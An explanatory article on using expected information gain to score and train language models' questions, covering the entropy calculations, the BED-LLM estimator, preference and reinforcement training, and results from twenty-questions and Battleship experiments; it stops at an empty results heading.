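# Expected information gain as a training reward for asking informative questions

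## What makes one question more informative than another?

Expected information gain (EIG) measures a question's value as the average amount by which its possible answers would reduce the questioner's uncertainty. The questioner can calculate it before asking. Statisticians have used EIG since the 1950s to choose between experiments, and psychologists have used it since the 1990s to study how people inquire. AI researchers now also use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model writes a question, a scoring procedure estimates the question's EIG, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely.

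Models need such training because requests leave things out. A person who asks a chatbot for a film to watch has tastes that the request does not mention, so the chatbot has to guess them or ask. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) observe in *BED-LLM* that language models often write a sensible question in isolation but struggle to adapt their next question to the answers they already have.

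Much of the research uses the game of twenty questions as its model case. One player, the answerer, thinks of an object, called the target, and the other, the questioner, tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024), the questioner receives a list of candidates at the start, and the game ends when it names the target or runs out of questions. The version in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) adds a third reply, "pass", for a question that is ambiguous or only partly true. The same kind of search also occurs outside this artificial game. Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015), in *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, give the example of emergency doctors, who check for one sign after another to rule out the lethal causes of a complaint.

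### Eight animals

At any point in the game the questioner has a belief, which is a probability for each possible target. Entropy, a quantity that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, condenses the belief into a single number for how uncertain it is:

H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

Here T is the unknown target, and the sum runs over every candidate t. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when the questioner is certain of the target. For a given number of candidates, it is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number.

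Suppose the candidates are a dog, a cat, a horse, a cow, an eagle, a duck, a salmon and a frog, all equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The questioner considers asking "Is it a bird?" If the answer is "yes", two animals remain and the entropy falls to 1 bit, so the information gain is 2 bits. If the answer is "no", six remain, the entropy is 2.58 bits, and the gain is only 0.42. A "yes" has a chance of two in eight and a "no" a chance of six in eight, so the average gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or 0.81 bits. That average is the question's EIG. In general, for a question q with possible answers a:

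EIG(q) = H(T) − Σ P(a | q) H(T | a, q)

The sum is the entropy the questioner expects to have left after hearing the answer. The same calculation gives these values for four opening questions.

| Question | Animals under "yes" / "no" | Gain after "yes" (bits) | Gain after "no" (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 4 / 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it a bird? | 2 / 6 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
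| Is it a cat? | 1 / 7 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Is it an animal? | 8 / 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 |

"Is it a cat?" can yield the most information, since a "yes" settles the matter. But seven times in eight the answer is "no", and the questioner learns very little. A question that splits the possibilities evenly yields one bit whatever the answer, which is more than the cat question yields on average. No yes-or-no question can average more than one bit, but a question with more possible answers, such as "How many legs does it have?", can.

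Questions of the kind in the last row do occur in practice. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had language models play a version of Battleship in which a player may ask about the hidden ships. They found that 14.6% of the questions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had an information gain of zero.

A question's EIG can rise or fall as the game goes on. "Is it a bird?" is worth 0.81 bits at the outset. Once the answerer has said that the target is not a mammal, four animals remain, two of them birds, and the question is worth a full bit. If the target had been a mammal, the question would be worth nothing. A questioner who adapts to the answers can therefore do better than even a carefully chosen fixed list of questions.

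A questioner who can always halve the candidates needs three questions for eight animals, because eight become four, four become two, and two become one. In a full game, twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ sequences, and each sequence can identify at most one target, so twenty answers can separate at most 1,048,576 targets. (If the rules count the final "Is it a duck?" as one of the twenty, the limit drops by half, to 524,288.) Real questioners usually do worse, because the language may offer no natural question that splits the remaining candidates evenly. Picking the question with the highest EIG also means looking only one turn ahead, and a slightly worse question now may set up better ones later. Grand and colleagues accept this limitation because exact planning over a whole game is computationally intractable in general, and they report that looking one step ahead works well in practice.

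When candidates are not equally likely, the most informative yes-or-no question is the one that splits the probability most evenly, regardless of how many candidates fall on each side. A single answer can then leave the questioner less certain than before. Suppose the questioner is 90% sure of the cat and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven animals. The entropy is 0.75 bits. If the answer to "Is it a cat?" is "no", seven equally likely animals remain and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. The information gain from that answer is negative, although the questioner has learned something true and important. The question's EIG is still positive, at 0.47 bits, because "yes" was nine times as likely. EIG is never negative for a questioner who updates by the rules of probability.

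### The same quantity from the side of the answer

There is a second way to write EIG, and it is often the easier one to use. Write A for the answer. The uncertainty about the target and the answer taken together is the same whichever of the two one learns first, so H(T) plus the expected entropy of A given T equals H(A) plus the expected entropy of T given A. Rearranging the terms gives:

EIG(q) = H(A | q) − Σ P(t) H(A | t, q)

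EIG is the entropy of the answer, H(A | q), called the predictive entropy, minus the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if the questioner already knew the target. In the animal game, the target determines the answer (if the target is a duck, the answer to "Is it a bird?" is "yes"), so the second term is zero and EIG equals the predictive entropy. The question about birds has a one-in-four chance of a "yes", so its EIG is 0.81 bits, as before.

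The subtracted term matters when a question is vague or asks for something the target does not determine. Choudhury and colleagues give an example, with illustrative figures, in which the target is a famous man born in the twentieth century and the candidates include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and Hugh Laurie. "Is this person European?" has a predictive entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing which man is the target would leave 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a predictive entropy of 0.89 bits. But hardly anyone knows what Hugh Laurie thinks about death metal, so 0.88 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the target were known, and the EIG is 0.01 bits. A questioner that sought only unpredictable answers would rate the two questions almost equally.

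The form is also practical for language models. A question usually has a few short possible answers, while the possible targets may be countless, so it is easier to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" than to everything a person might want. Extracting those probabilities from a model is a separate problem, and it is harder than it looks from the formula.

### Unreliable answers

People misread questions and press the wrong button. Grand and colleagues allow for this in their Battleship game, where a "Captain" asks yes-or-no questions and a "Spotter", who can see the whole board, replies. They treat the reply as the true answer sent down a faulty line that flips it with a fixed probability. If e is that error rate and p is the chance that the true answer is "yes", then:

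EIG = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The expression e + (1 − 2e)p is the probability of hearing "yes", whether correctly or by mistake, and H(e) is the uncertainty due to the faulty line alone. The formula is a special case of the answer-side form of EIG.

If one in ten answers to "Is it a mammal?" is wrong, the chance of hearing "yes" is still one half, so the EIG is H(0.5) − H(0.1), or 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The errors remove almost half the value of the best question on the list, leaving it about as informative as "Is it a cat?" with a perfect answerer. Twenty such answers carry at most 10.6 bits instead of 20, roughly enough to separate 1,600 equally likely targets instead of a million. The people in Grand and colleagues' study had a similar error rate, answering 92.5% of the questions correctly.

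Unreliable answers also change how the questioner should update. After a "yes" to the mammal question, it can no longer rule out the four other animals. Each mammal now has a probability of 22.5%, and each of the others has 2.5%. Asking the same question again can therefore be useful. If the errors are independent, a second "Is it a mammal?" provides another 0.21 bits, whereas it would provide no information if the answerer were perfect. It also provides none if the answerer believes that ducks are mammals, because they will make the same mistake again.

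A single error rate for all questions is a simplification. Grand and colleagues found that language models playing the Spotter made markedly more errors when a question depended on earlier turns or was vaguely worded. A better model would let e vary with the question, giving higher scores to questions that are easy to answer as well as evenly split.

### Naming a candidate or asking about a feature

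Psychologists were classifying questions well before most of them used entropy to measure information. In 1966 Frederic Mosher and Joan Hornsby gave children a version of twenty questions and distinguished two strategies, which Ruggeri and Lombrozo describe in detail. A constraint-seeking question asks about a feature that several candidates share, such as "Does it have four legs?" A hypothesis-testing question, which psychologists mostly call "hypothesis-scanning", names one candidate, as in "Is it the dog?" A question's wording does not always show which type it is. Ruggeri and Feufel (2015), in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, point out that "Does it bark?" sounds like a question about a feature, but if the list contains only one dog, it rules out exactly as many candidates as "Is it the dog?"

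Young children rely heavily on naming. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* cites a study in which about 95% of preschoolers' questions tested a single hypothesis, against 83% in second grade, and other studies in which constraint-seeking questions made up 80% of what fifth graders asked. It is tempting to conclude that good questioners ask about features and poor ones name candidates. That holds when the candidates are numerous and equally likely. With ten of them, a feature that only two share gives an EIG of 0.72 bits, and naming one candidate gives 0.47. (Ruggeri and Lombrozo print 0.15 for the latter, but that is the gain after a "no" alone; it leaves out the one time in ten when the guess is right.)

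Constraint-seeking questions have less of an advantage when a few candidates hold most of the probability. Ruggeri and Lombrozo asked children and young adults to find out why a man was late for work, and in one condition they made some of ten possible causes much more frequent than others. Naming a cause that accounts for a quarter of all late arrivals has an EIG of 0.81 bits, which is higher than that of many questions about features. Naming one with a probability of one half has an EIG of one bit, the most any yes-or-no question can have. When two equally likely candidates are left, naming one is as informative as asking a constraint-seeking question. The participants seem to have had some sense of this, because every age group, from seven-year-olds up, asked more constraint-seeking questions when the causes were equally likely and a guess was least likely to be right. The share of constraint-seeking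 questions is therefore a rough indicator of quality at best, and a language model that names a candidate late in the game may be asking the best question available.

### From choosing experiments to training models

The measure comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's entropy, originally devised for communication, to what a scientist knows before and after an experiment. The calculation starts from a prior, the scientist's belief before seeing any data. Lindley meant the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. This restriction still matters because a question can remove a great deal of uncertainty without affecting what the questioner does next. A different measure, the value of information, accounts for a question's effect on decisions.

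In 1992 David MacKay applied the idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He argued that a program that can choose which measurements to learn from will learn more efficiently if it chooses the ones it expects to be most informative. He thought the main weakness of the approach might be that it assumes the list of hypotheses is correct. The animal game shows how this assumption can mislead the questioner. Suppose the answerer is thinking of a penguin, which is not among the eight candidates. The questioner learns that the animal is not a mammal, is a bird, and is not a duck. Each question had an EIG of one bit and each answer was true, but the entropy is now zero and the questioner is certain that the animal is an eagle.

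Psychologists took up the measure soon afterwards, at first to defend human reasoning. In a well-known puzzle by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, since only these could break the rule, but only 4% of people choose that pair, while 46% choose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, calculated the expected information gain of each card for someone deciding whether the rule holds or whether letters and numbers are unrelated. If the two properties in the rule are rare, as they argue properties in everyday causal rules generally are, the 2 has a higher expected information gain than the 7. The K has zero expected information gain under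 any assumptions. On this account the popular choice is sensible, but this defence depends on the assumption of rarity. Karl Christoph Klauer objected that a theory of choice should be based on the gains and losses from decisions; Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Information gain and decision-theoretic approaches to data selection*, replied that the two approaches are equally well justified.

People do less well when they have to invent the question themselves. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, showed 40 people 18 partly uncovered Battleship boards and let them ask almost anything that had a one-word answer. Of the 605 questions the researchers could score, only 3% were worthless, but the best available questions were rare, and on all 18 boards the most common level of EIG was well below the maximum. When other participants judged ready-made questions, they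 strongly preferred the best ones, so the difficulty seems to lie more in thinking of a good question than in recognising one. One way people cope is by reusing earlier questions. Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis (2025), in *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, found that both children and adults do this, and do it more often when the old question is informative in the new situation. EIG is not a complete theory of human curiosity, as Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019) argue in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, but it can still be a good standard for training a machine.

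Wang and Lake (2019), in *Modeling Question Asking Using Neural Program Generation*, used expected information gain (EIG) as a training reward before the current generation of language models. Their neural network wrote Battleship questions as short computer programs, which made the EIG easy to compute. They first used the EIG itself as the reward, but the network settled on a very small set of high-scoring questions. They then gave a reward of 1 for any question above 0.95 bits, 0 for a weaker one and −1 for an invalid one. Work on language models mostly uses two newer training methods.

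Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with one output in each pair labelled as better. In the animal game, the prompt would be the list of candidates and the dialogue so far, with "Is it a mammal?" as the preferred question and "Is it a cat?" as the rejected one. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the preferred question and away from the rejected one, measuring the shift against a frozen copy of the original model to keep the new model from straying too far. Standard DPO uses only which question is better, not by how much, so it treats a pair of questions worth 1 and 0.81 bits the same as a pair worth 1 and 0 bits.

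Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well. The model produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes several outputs from the same starting point, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the four opening questions about the animals formed such a group, with EIG as the reward, the average would be 0.59 bits. "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it a bird?" would become more likely, and "Is it an animal?" would become much less likely. "Is it a cat?", at 0.54 bits, would become slightly less likely, though it would have become more likely in a group whose average was below 0.54.

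## How can the information gain of a question in plain language be estimated?

In the animal game, the questioner starts with eight candidates and a probability for each, which is enough to calculate the EIG of a question. A language model guessing what a stranger is thinking of has no such list. It has learned a lot about animals and film stars, but it outputs only probabilities for the next piece of text. To calculate EIG, a researcher must first use that output to construct a set of candidates and their probabilities.

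The obvious method is to ask the model for a name many times and count the replies, but this can severely underestimate the uncertainty about the target. Rainforth (2026) gives an example in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*. The dialogue had established that the target was a famous person known for contributions to the arts and not to science. Two hundred separate requests for a name produced only six people, and 93 of the replies were Vincent van Gogh. The entropy of that distribution is about 2 bits, the same as for four equally likely people, although thousands of artists fit the description.

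The replies can also contradict the dialogue. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, earlier answers had established that the target was male and had links to civil rights or social justice. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed fifteen names, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, both women. Both overconfidence and contradiction became worse as the dialogue grew longer.

### Building a belief set

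BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, works around these faults without changing the model. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that grew out of Lindley's measure. A program calls the model repeatedly and goes through the following steps at each turn:

1. The model lists candidate targets that fit the dialogue so far. It writes them all in one response, under an instruction to vary them, since separate requests would keep producing van Gogh. A high sampling temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance, adds further variety.
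2. The program checks each candidate against every earlier answer. The model gives the probability of the recorded answer on the supposition that the candidate is the target, and the program discards the candidate if that probability is below 0.2.
3. Candidates from the previous turn that also fit the latest answer join the survivors, and duplicates drop out. If fewer than 15 candidates remain, the program goes back to the first step, up to three times.
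4. All remaining candidates receive equal weight. They form the belief set.
5. The model reads the belief set and proposes 15 questions that would divide it into roughly equal parts.
6. For every pairing of a question with a candidate, the model gives the probability of each possible answer.
7. The program calculates the EIG of each question, asks the one with the highest value and adds the answer to the dialogue. When a single candidate is left, it asks about that candidate by name.

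The model's own probabilities are a poor guide to which animals people think of, so equal weights can work better, even though more people think of a dog than of a dugong. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) compared the two weightings in a ten-question version of the game. It scored each method by the true animal's place in a ranked list of ten guesses, with 10 points for first place and none if the animal was missing. With GPT-3.5-turbo, equal weights scored 6.2 after ten questions, plain prompting (where the model writes a question without any calculation) scored 4.9, and the model's probabilities scored 4.1. The order was the same with Llama-3-70B. With GPT-4o-mini, the model's probabilities beat plain prompting but still scored below equal weights.

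Renewing the belief set at each turn also partly protects against the penguin problem, in which the true target is missing from the list. The program can find the penguin later, if the model generates less familiar names once the answers have ruled out the better-known birds, but it can't find a target that the model never generates.

A mistake by the answerer can make the filter discard the target. Suppose the target is a duck and the answerer mistakenly says that it is not a bird. For a duck, the model will give "no" a probability close to zero, so the program discards the duck, and does so again whenever it reappears on a later list. A questioner who updated by the rules of probability and allowed for errors would only have lowered the duck's probability. The threshold of 0.2 helps in a different case, where the model is unsure of the right answer for a candidate.

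### The estimator

The calculation in the last step uses the answer-side form of EIG. Let t₁ to t_N be the candidates in the belief set. The first step is to average the answer probabilities over the candidates:

p̄(a) = (1/N) Σₙ P(a | tₙ, q)

The estimate is then:

EIG(q) ≈ −Σₐ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a) + (1/N) Σₙ Σₐ P(a | tₙ, q) log₂ P(a | tₙ, q)

The estimate is the entropy of the answer probabilities averaged over the candidates (the predictive entropy), minus the average of the entropies of each candidate's answer probabilities. Statisticians call this a Rao-Blackwellised estimator because it uses the full probabilities instead of drawing a random "yes" or "no" for each candidate, which makes the result less noisy.

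The questions about Europe and heavy metal from the previous section illustrate the two parts. Choudhury and colleagues report only the totals, so the probabilities of "yes" in this table are invented, but they reproduce those totals.

| Candidate | "Is this person European?" | "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Steve Irwin | 0.02 | 0.35 |
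| Hugh Laurie | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Banksy | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Elvis Presley | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Average of the entropies (bits) | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| EIG (bits) | 0.80 | 0.01 |

In the first column, the answer is nearly certain for each man but differs between men. In the second, the answer is about equally uncertain for every man, so hearing it would barely change the belief. The example includes three more questions, two of which score about zero. "Was this person born in Antarctica?" does so because the answer is "no" for everyone, and "Was this person born in the 19th century?" because an earlier answer has already placed the birth in the 20th. The third, "Is this person an artist?", scores 0.15 bits. It splits the candidates unevenly, and its average entropy of 0.41 bits suggests that the model is unsure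 whether singers and actors count.

A sample of 15 candidates is often enough for choosing a question, even when the target could be any celebrity in the world, because the entropy of a yes-or-no answer changes little near an even split. If a question divides all possible targets in half, a random sample of 15 might easily divide ten to five, but that split still scores 0.92 bits. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined in detail, five questions ranked in the same order with ten candidates as with 85. Small samples are less reliable for rare features. If one target in twenty has some feature, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no such target, and a question about the feature would then appear worthless.

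### Why unpredictable answers are not enough

Several earlier methods use only the first part of the estimator, the predictive entropy, and ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. This is simpler, but it can favour questions whose answers are irrelevant. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a program that is meant to learn a person's taste in films and could ask about ice cream. Suppose that four flavours are equally popular among people of every taste in films. The predictive entropy is 2 bits, twice the maximum for a yes-or-no question. But knowing the person's taste in films perfectly would not make the flavour easier to guess, so the same 2 bits remain and the EIG is zero. A program that maximised predictive entropy would ask about ice cream before almost any question about films.

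Leaving out the second part does not even save computing time, since both parts use the same answer probabilities.

Gaps in the model's knowledge also affect the second part. P(a | t, q) can be close to one half because the target leaves the answer open, as with Hugh Laurie and death metal, or because the model hasn't learned a definite fact, such as whether dugongs have fingernails. The estimator treats both cases alike. This is reasonable for the questioner, because a model that hasn't learned which animals have fingernails can't make much use of the answer. But the estimate will be too low for some questions that a zoologist would find useful.

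### The twenty-questions experiment

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM with six models on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things. The questioner knew only the target's category. A second copy of the same model played the answerer and saw the target but not the questioner's calculations. After each turn, the researchers took the questioner's best guess and compared its spelling with the target's. These guesses did not count as questions, so the success rate is the share of targets for which the best guess was right by the end of the game.

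They compared the full method with simpler ones and with versions of itself that had one component changed. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, in percent:

| How the questioner chooses its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting, with written reasoning first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the belief set | 83 | 63 | 40 |
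| Full EIG (BED-LLM) | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Predictive entropy only | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Full EIG, unfiltered beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full EIG, answer sampled before target | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Model picks from the same 15 questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |

With 100 targets per set, the standard errors are about 3 to 5 percentage points, so the five-point gap between full EIG and predictive entropy on animals could be chance. But chance could not explain the overall pattern, in which full EIG had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and target set. Its average gain over prompting alone across the 18 is 40 points, slightly more than the 37.4 in the paper's introduction.

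Subtracting the second part of the estimator raised the success rate by about 9 points on animals, 10 on things and 20 on celebrities, averaged over the six models. The gain was probably largest for celebrities because questions about people are more often vague or a matter of opinion than questions about animals. The answer probabilities alone contributed little, since choosing questions by predictive entropy did only slightly better than choosing those that split the candidates evenly, even though the even split assumes a definite answer for each candidate.

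Filtering mattered even more. Without it, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, well below the 45% for prompting alone. The calculation was the same, but it ran on candidates that the dialogue had already excluded. Across all models and target sets, EIG with unfiltered beliefs did worse than plain prompting in 11 of the 18 cases. Given the same belief set and the same 15 questions, GPT-4o did much worse when it picked the most informative question itself than when a program calculated the EIG (last row of the table).

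In one experiment, however, BED-LLM had a lower success rate than plain prompting of the same model. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, tested it on animals with Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model than most of the six. Their rules were stricter, requiring a correct guess within the twenty turns, and this may explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that the procedure is less robust than 18 wins out of 18 imply.

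All six models in the original experiment date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before replying. The gain over prompting may be smaller for current models. Kobalczyk and colleagues found a smaller advantage from EIG with GPT-4o-mini than with the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo, and in the table above, a short piece of written reasoning closed part of the gap for GPT-4o.

### Target first or answer first

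The row for "answer sampled before target" concerns a choice that does not exist in ordinary probability theory. The probability that the target is an eagle and that the answer to "Can it fly?" is "yes" can be calculated in two ways, and they must agree:

P(eagle) × P(yes | eagle) = P(yes) × P(eagle | yes)

A language model estimates each of the four factors from a separate prompt, so the two products can differ. Suppose the only candidates are an eagle and a salmon. When asked to name the animal, the model picks each half the time, and it gives a "yes" to flying a probability of 1 for the eagle and 0 for the salmon. The probability of an eagle together with a "yes" is then 0.5, and the expected information gain is 1 bit. But when asked directly whether the unknown animal can fly, the same model might answer "yes" only 30% of the time, then always name the eagle after a "yes" and the salmon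 after a "no". The probability is then 0.3, and the expected information gain is 0.88 bits. Because the two orders can give different results, the program has to use one of them consistently.

Choudhury and colleagues sample the target first. They argue that the program needs only samples from the first factor, and language models are good at producing samples, even of complicated things. The program needs probabilities from the second factor to calculate an entropy. These are easier to get for a "yes" or "no" than for a target, especially if the target is a paragraph about someone's taste in films, which the model could word in countless ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also has a language model play twenty questions about animals, likewise measures entropy over the answers because the set of targets is too large.

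Sampling the answer first also means computing the questioner's current belief about the target by averaging over the possible answers to its next question. That belief then changes with the question being considered, which it should not do.

The order should be reversed when the targets are few and simple and the answers are long and free-form, as might be the case for a program that has to decide among three diagnoses from a patient's own description. When the target is code, Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about the code's output rather than its text, since many different programs do the same thing.

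### Methods that assume one true answer

Two earlier methods avoid answer probabilities by assuming that each candidate has exactly one answer to each question. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the model sort the candidates into separate "yes" and "no" groups. EIG then equals the predictive entropy, as in the animal game. To penalise lopsided questions more heavily, the method divides EIG by a number that grows with the difference between the two groups. This adjustment made little difference in tests with GPT-3.5. The success rate rose from 41.4% to 44.2% on one set of twenty-questions targets, stayed the same on another and fell slightly in a troubleshooting task.

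The more distinctive part of their method is looking more than one question ahead. For each candidate question, the model generates follow-up questions for both possible answers and repeats this to a depth of up to three questions. The program adds up the information gained along the branches and asks the question with the highest expected total. With GPT-4 and a known list of 111 everyday items, this raised the success rate from 50.5% to 71.2%. When GPT-4 had to generate the possible items itself, the gain was smaller, from 48.6% to 55.3%. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the gain was larger without the list (18 points) than with it (14 points). Across five models and five datasets, including medical diagnosis and technical support, the average relative improvement over plain prompting was 38.1%. Looking one question ahead gave strong results, and greater depth improved them gradually.

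Hu and colleagues acknowledge the assumption's weak point. A patient without a fever may still have Covid-19, so the answer "no" should make the disease less likely without removing it from the list. They suggest updating probabilities instead of eliminating candidates. BED-LLM does this only in part, because it uses probabilities to score a question but a fixed threshold to decide which candidates to keep after the answer. *BALAR* (2026) describes a fuller version. It breaks the target down into several features, keeps a probability for every combination of their values and updates all of these probabilities in ordinary program code after each answer. An answer that is unlikely under a combination lowers that combination's probability without deleting it. The method requires the features and their possible values to be explicit, and its initial belief treats the features as independent.

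This explicit structure also makes it possible to bound how much information is lost by looking only one question ahead. If the answers to different questions are independent once the target is known, always asking the question with the highest EIG yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best fixed set of the same number of questions.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also assume one true answer, but their aim is for a model to clarify requests that several solutions would satisfy. If all solutions that fit the request are equally likely, an even split among the possible answers is again best, however many answers there are. Their program samples solutions, works out each one's answer to every proposed question and counts how many solutions give each answer. They note that people sometimes answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but they treat such replies as random noise and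 leave them out of their mathematical model.

In programming, the assumption is close to exact. A candidate solution is a program, a question is a test case, and running the program gives the answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues let the model propose five tests, put the one with the highest EIG to an answerer that had the reference solution, and discarded all programs that failed. On HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, 85.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs were correct after four true-or-false questions chosen this way, compared with 70.8% when the model wrote the questions without selection. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 81.5% and 79.6% on HumanEval, a difference within the margin of error, but 75.3% and 62.9% on the harder problems of a collection called APPS.

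Asking for the program's output on a given input, instead of a "true" or "false", raised GPT-4o-mini's result on APPS to 87.2%. Such a question can yield more than one bit of information, but it takes a person more work to answer.

### The cost of each question

With 15 questions and 15 candidates, BED-LLM needs answer probabilities for 225 question-candidate pairs before it can ask anything, in addition to the calls that generate and check the candidates. Choudhury and colleagues timed each method on all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B. Prompting alone took 26 minutes, and BED-LLM took nearly two and a half hours, more than five times as long. Splitting the candidates evenly took about the same time as BED-LLM, while letting the model pick from the proposed questions took 45 minutes. Sampling the answer before the target took over 41 hours because the program had to calculate probabilities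 for whole names.

Kobalczyk and colleagues follow a convention of experimental design and treat the computation as negligible compared with the resources needed to get an answer. That is plausible if the answer comes from a laboratory experiment or a busy specialist, but in a chat the person has to wait for the calculation at every turn. Each kind of task also needs its own prompts for generating candidates and its own definition of the target.

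Training can do most of the computation in advance, so that the trained model can ask directly, without a belief set or a list of alternatives. Statisticians call this amortisation. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that models ask poor clarifying questions because their training text contains few good ones, and propose using their method to produce more. Hartmann and colleagues use BED-LLM's estimator as a reward during training and report that running the trained model takes less than a twenty-fifth of the computation that BED-LLM needs. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies amortisation to models that reason in writing before they ask.

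## What does a model learn from pairs of better and worse questions?

The simplest way to teach a model to ask without doing the calculation is to show it good questions. Wang and Lake tried this with their Battleship network, alongside the reward described earlier. They generated 2,000 boards, sampled ten questions for each, favouring those with high EIG, and pretrained the network on them. They then trained it further on about 600 questions that people had asked. The pretraining helped the network predict people's questions, but a network trained only on the computed questions predicted them poorly, because people ask rather different questions. On new boards, only 45.7% of the fully trained network's questions were worth more than 0.95 bits, compared with 94.9% for the best network trained with the reward.

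Qi, Zhang and Manning (2020), in *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused*, used reinforcement learning in open conversation, where a student asks a teacher about a topic and only the teacher can see the relevant text. They considered measures from information theory but judged them impractical because they would have had to specify every possible state of the world. Instead, a question scored well if a question-answering program's reply to it shared few words with any earlier answer. "What else?" nearly always scores well on this measure, so they added an equally weighted reward for questions that fit the conversation so far.

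Training raised the new-word score from 0.66 to 0.75, above the 0.64 scored by the questions people had asked in those conversations. Two doctoral students then ranked the questions for 200 turns without knowing where each came from. They preferred the trained model's question to the untrained model's in 29% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 18.5%, with the rest tied. But they preferred the human question to the trained model's in 56% of comparisons, and the trained model's in only 18%.

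### Making the pairs

In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Davide Mazzaccara, Alberto Testoni and Raffaella Bernardi used EIG to train Llama 2-Chat 7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. The model acted as questioner, annotator and answerer, and no person or stronger model supplied any labels. As questioner, it read a list of eight candidates and wrote a question. As annotator, it answered that question once for each candidate, which gave the split and therefore the EIG. If the split was uneven, the questioner wrote new questions until one divided the candidates exactly in half. As answerer, the model then replied on behalf of the target, and the game continued with the four remaining candidates.

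The researchers ran 10,000 such games with 66 everyday concepts from six categories, such as mammals, fruit and weapons. Each list held four items from each of two categories, so asking about the category was always a perfect first question. Generating the games took about four days on a single consumer graphics card.

Each question that split the candidates evenly became the preferred half of a pair, and a failed attempt became the rejected half. The researchers kept only failures with an EIG below 0.8, and ended up with 55,000 pairs for DPO. They treated all candidates as equally likely, so the split alone fixes the EIG:

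| Candidates left | Split | EIG (bits) | Place in the training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 / 4 | 1 | preferred |
| 8 | 3 / 5 | 0.95 | none |
| 8 | 2 / 6 | 0.81 | none |
| 8 | 1 / 7 | 0.54 | rejected |
| 8 | 0 / 8 | 0 | rejected |
| 4 | 2 / 2 | 1 | preferred |
| 4 | 1 / 3 | 0.81 | none |
| 4 | 0 / 4 | 0 | rejected |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 | preferred |
| 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 | rejected |

The table lists only eight, four and two candidates because every earlier question in a training game was also a perfect one. The threshold of 0.8 is very lenient. On the first turn, with eight candidates, a rejected question singles out one of them or none, and on later turns, with four or two, it rules out nothing. "Is it a bird?", which splits the eight animals of the first section two to six, would not appear in any pair. The model therefore sees only perfect questions next to poor ones and gets no practice in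 telling a good question from a slightly better one.

Whether the pairs favor naming a candidate also depends on how many candidates remain. "Is it the dog?" is a rejected question when eight remain, appears in no pair when four remain, and is a preferred question when two remain. Once a single candidate is left, every question has an EIG of zero, so the model can't learn from the pairs that it should now name that candidate.

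### Results on five sets of games

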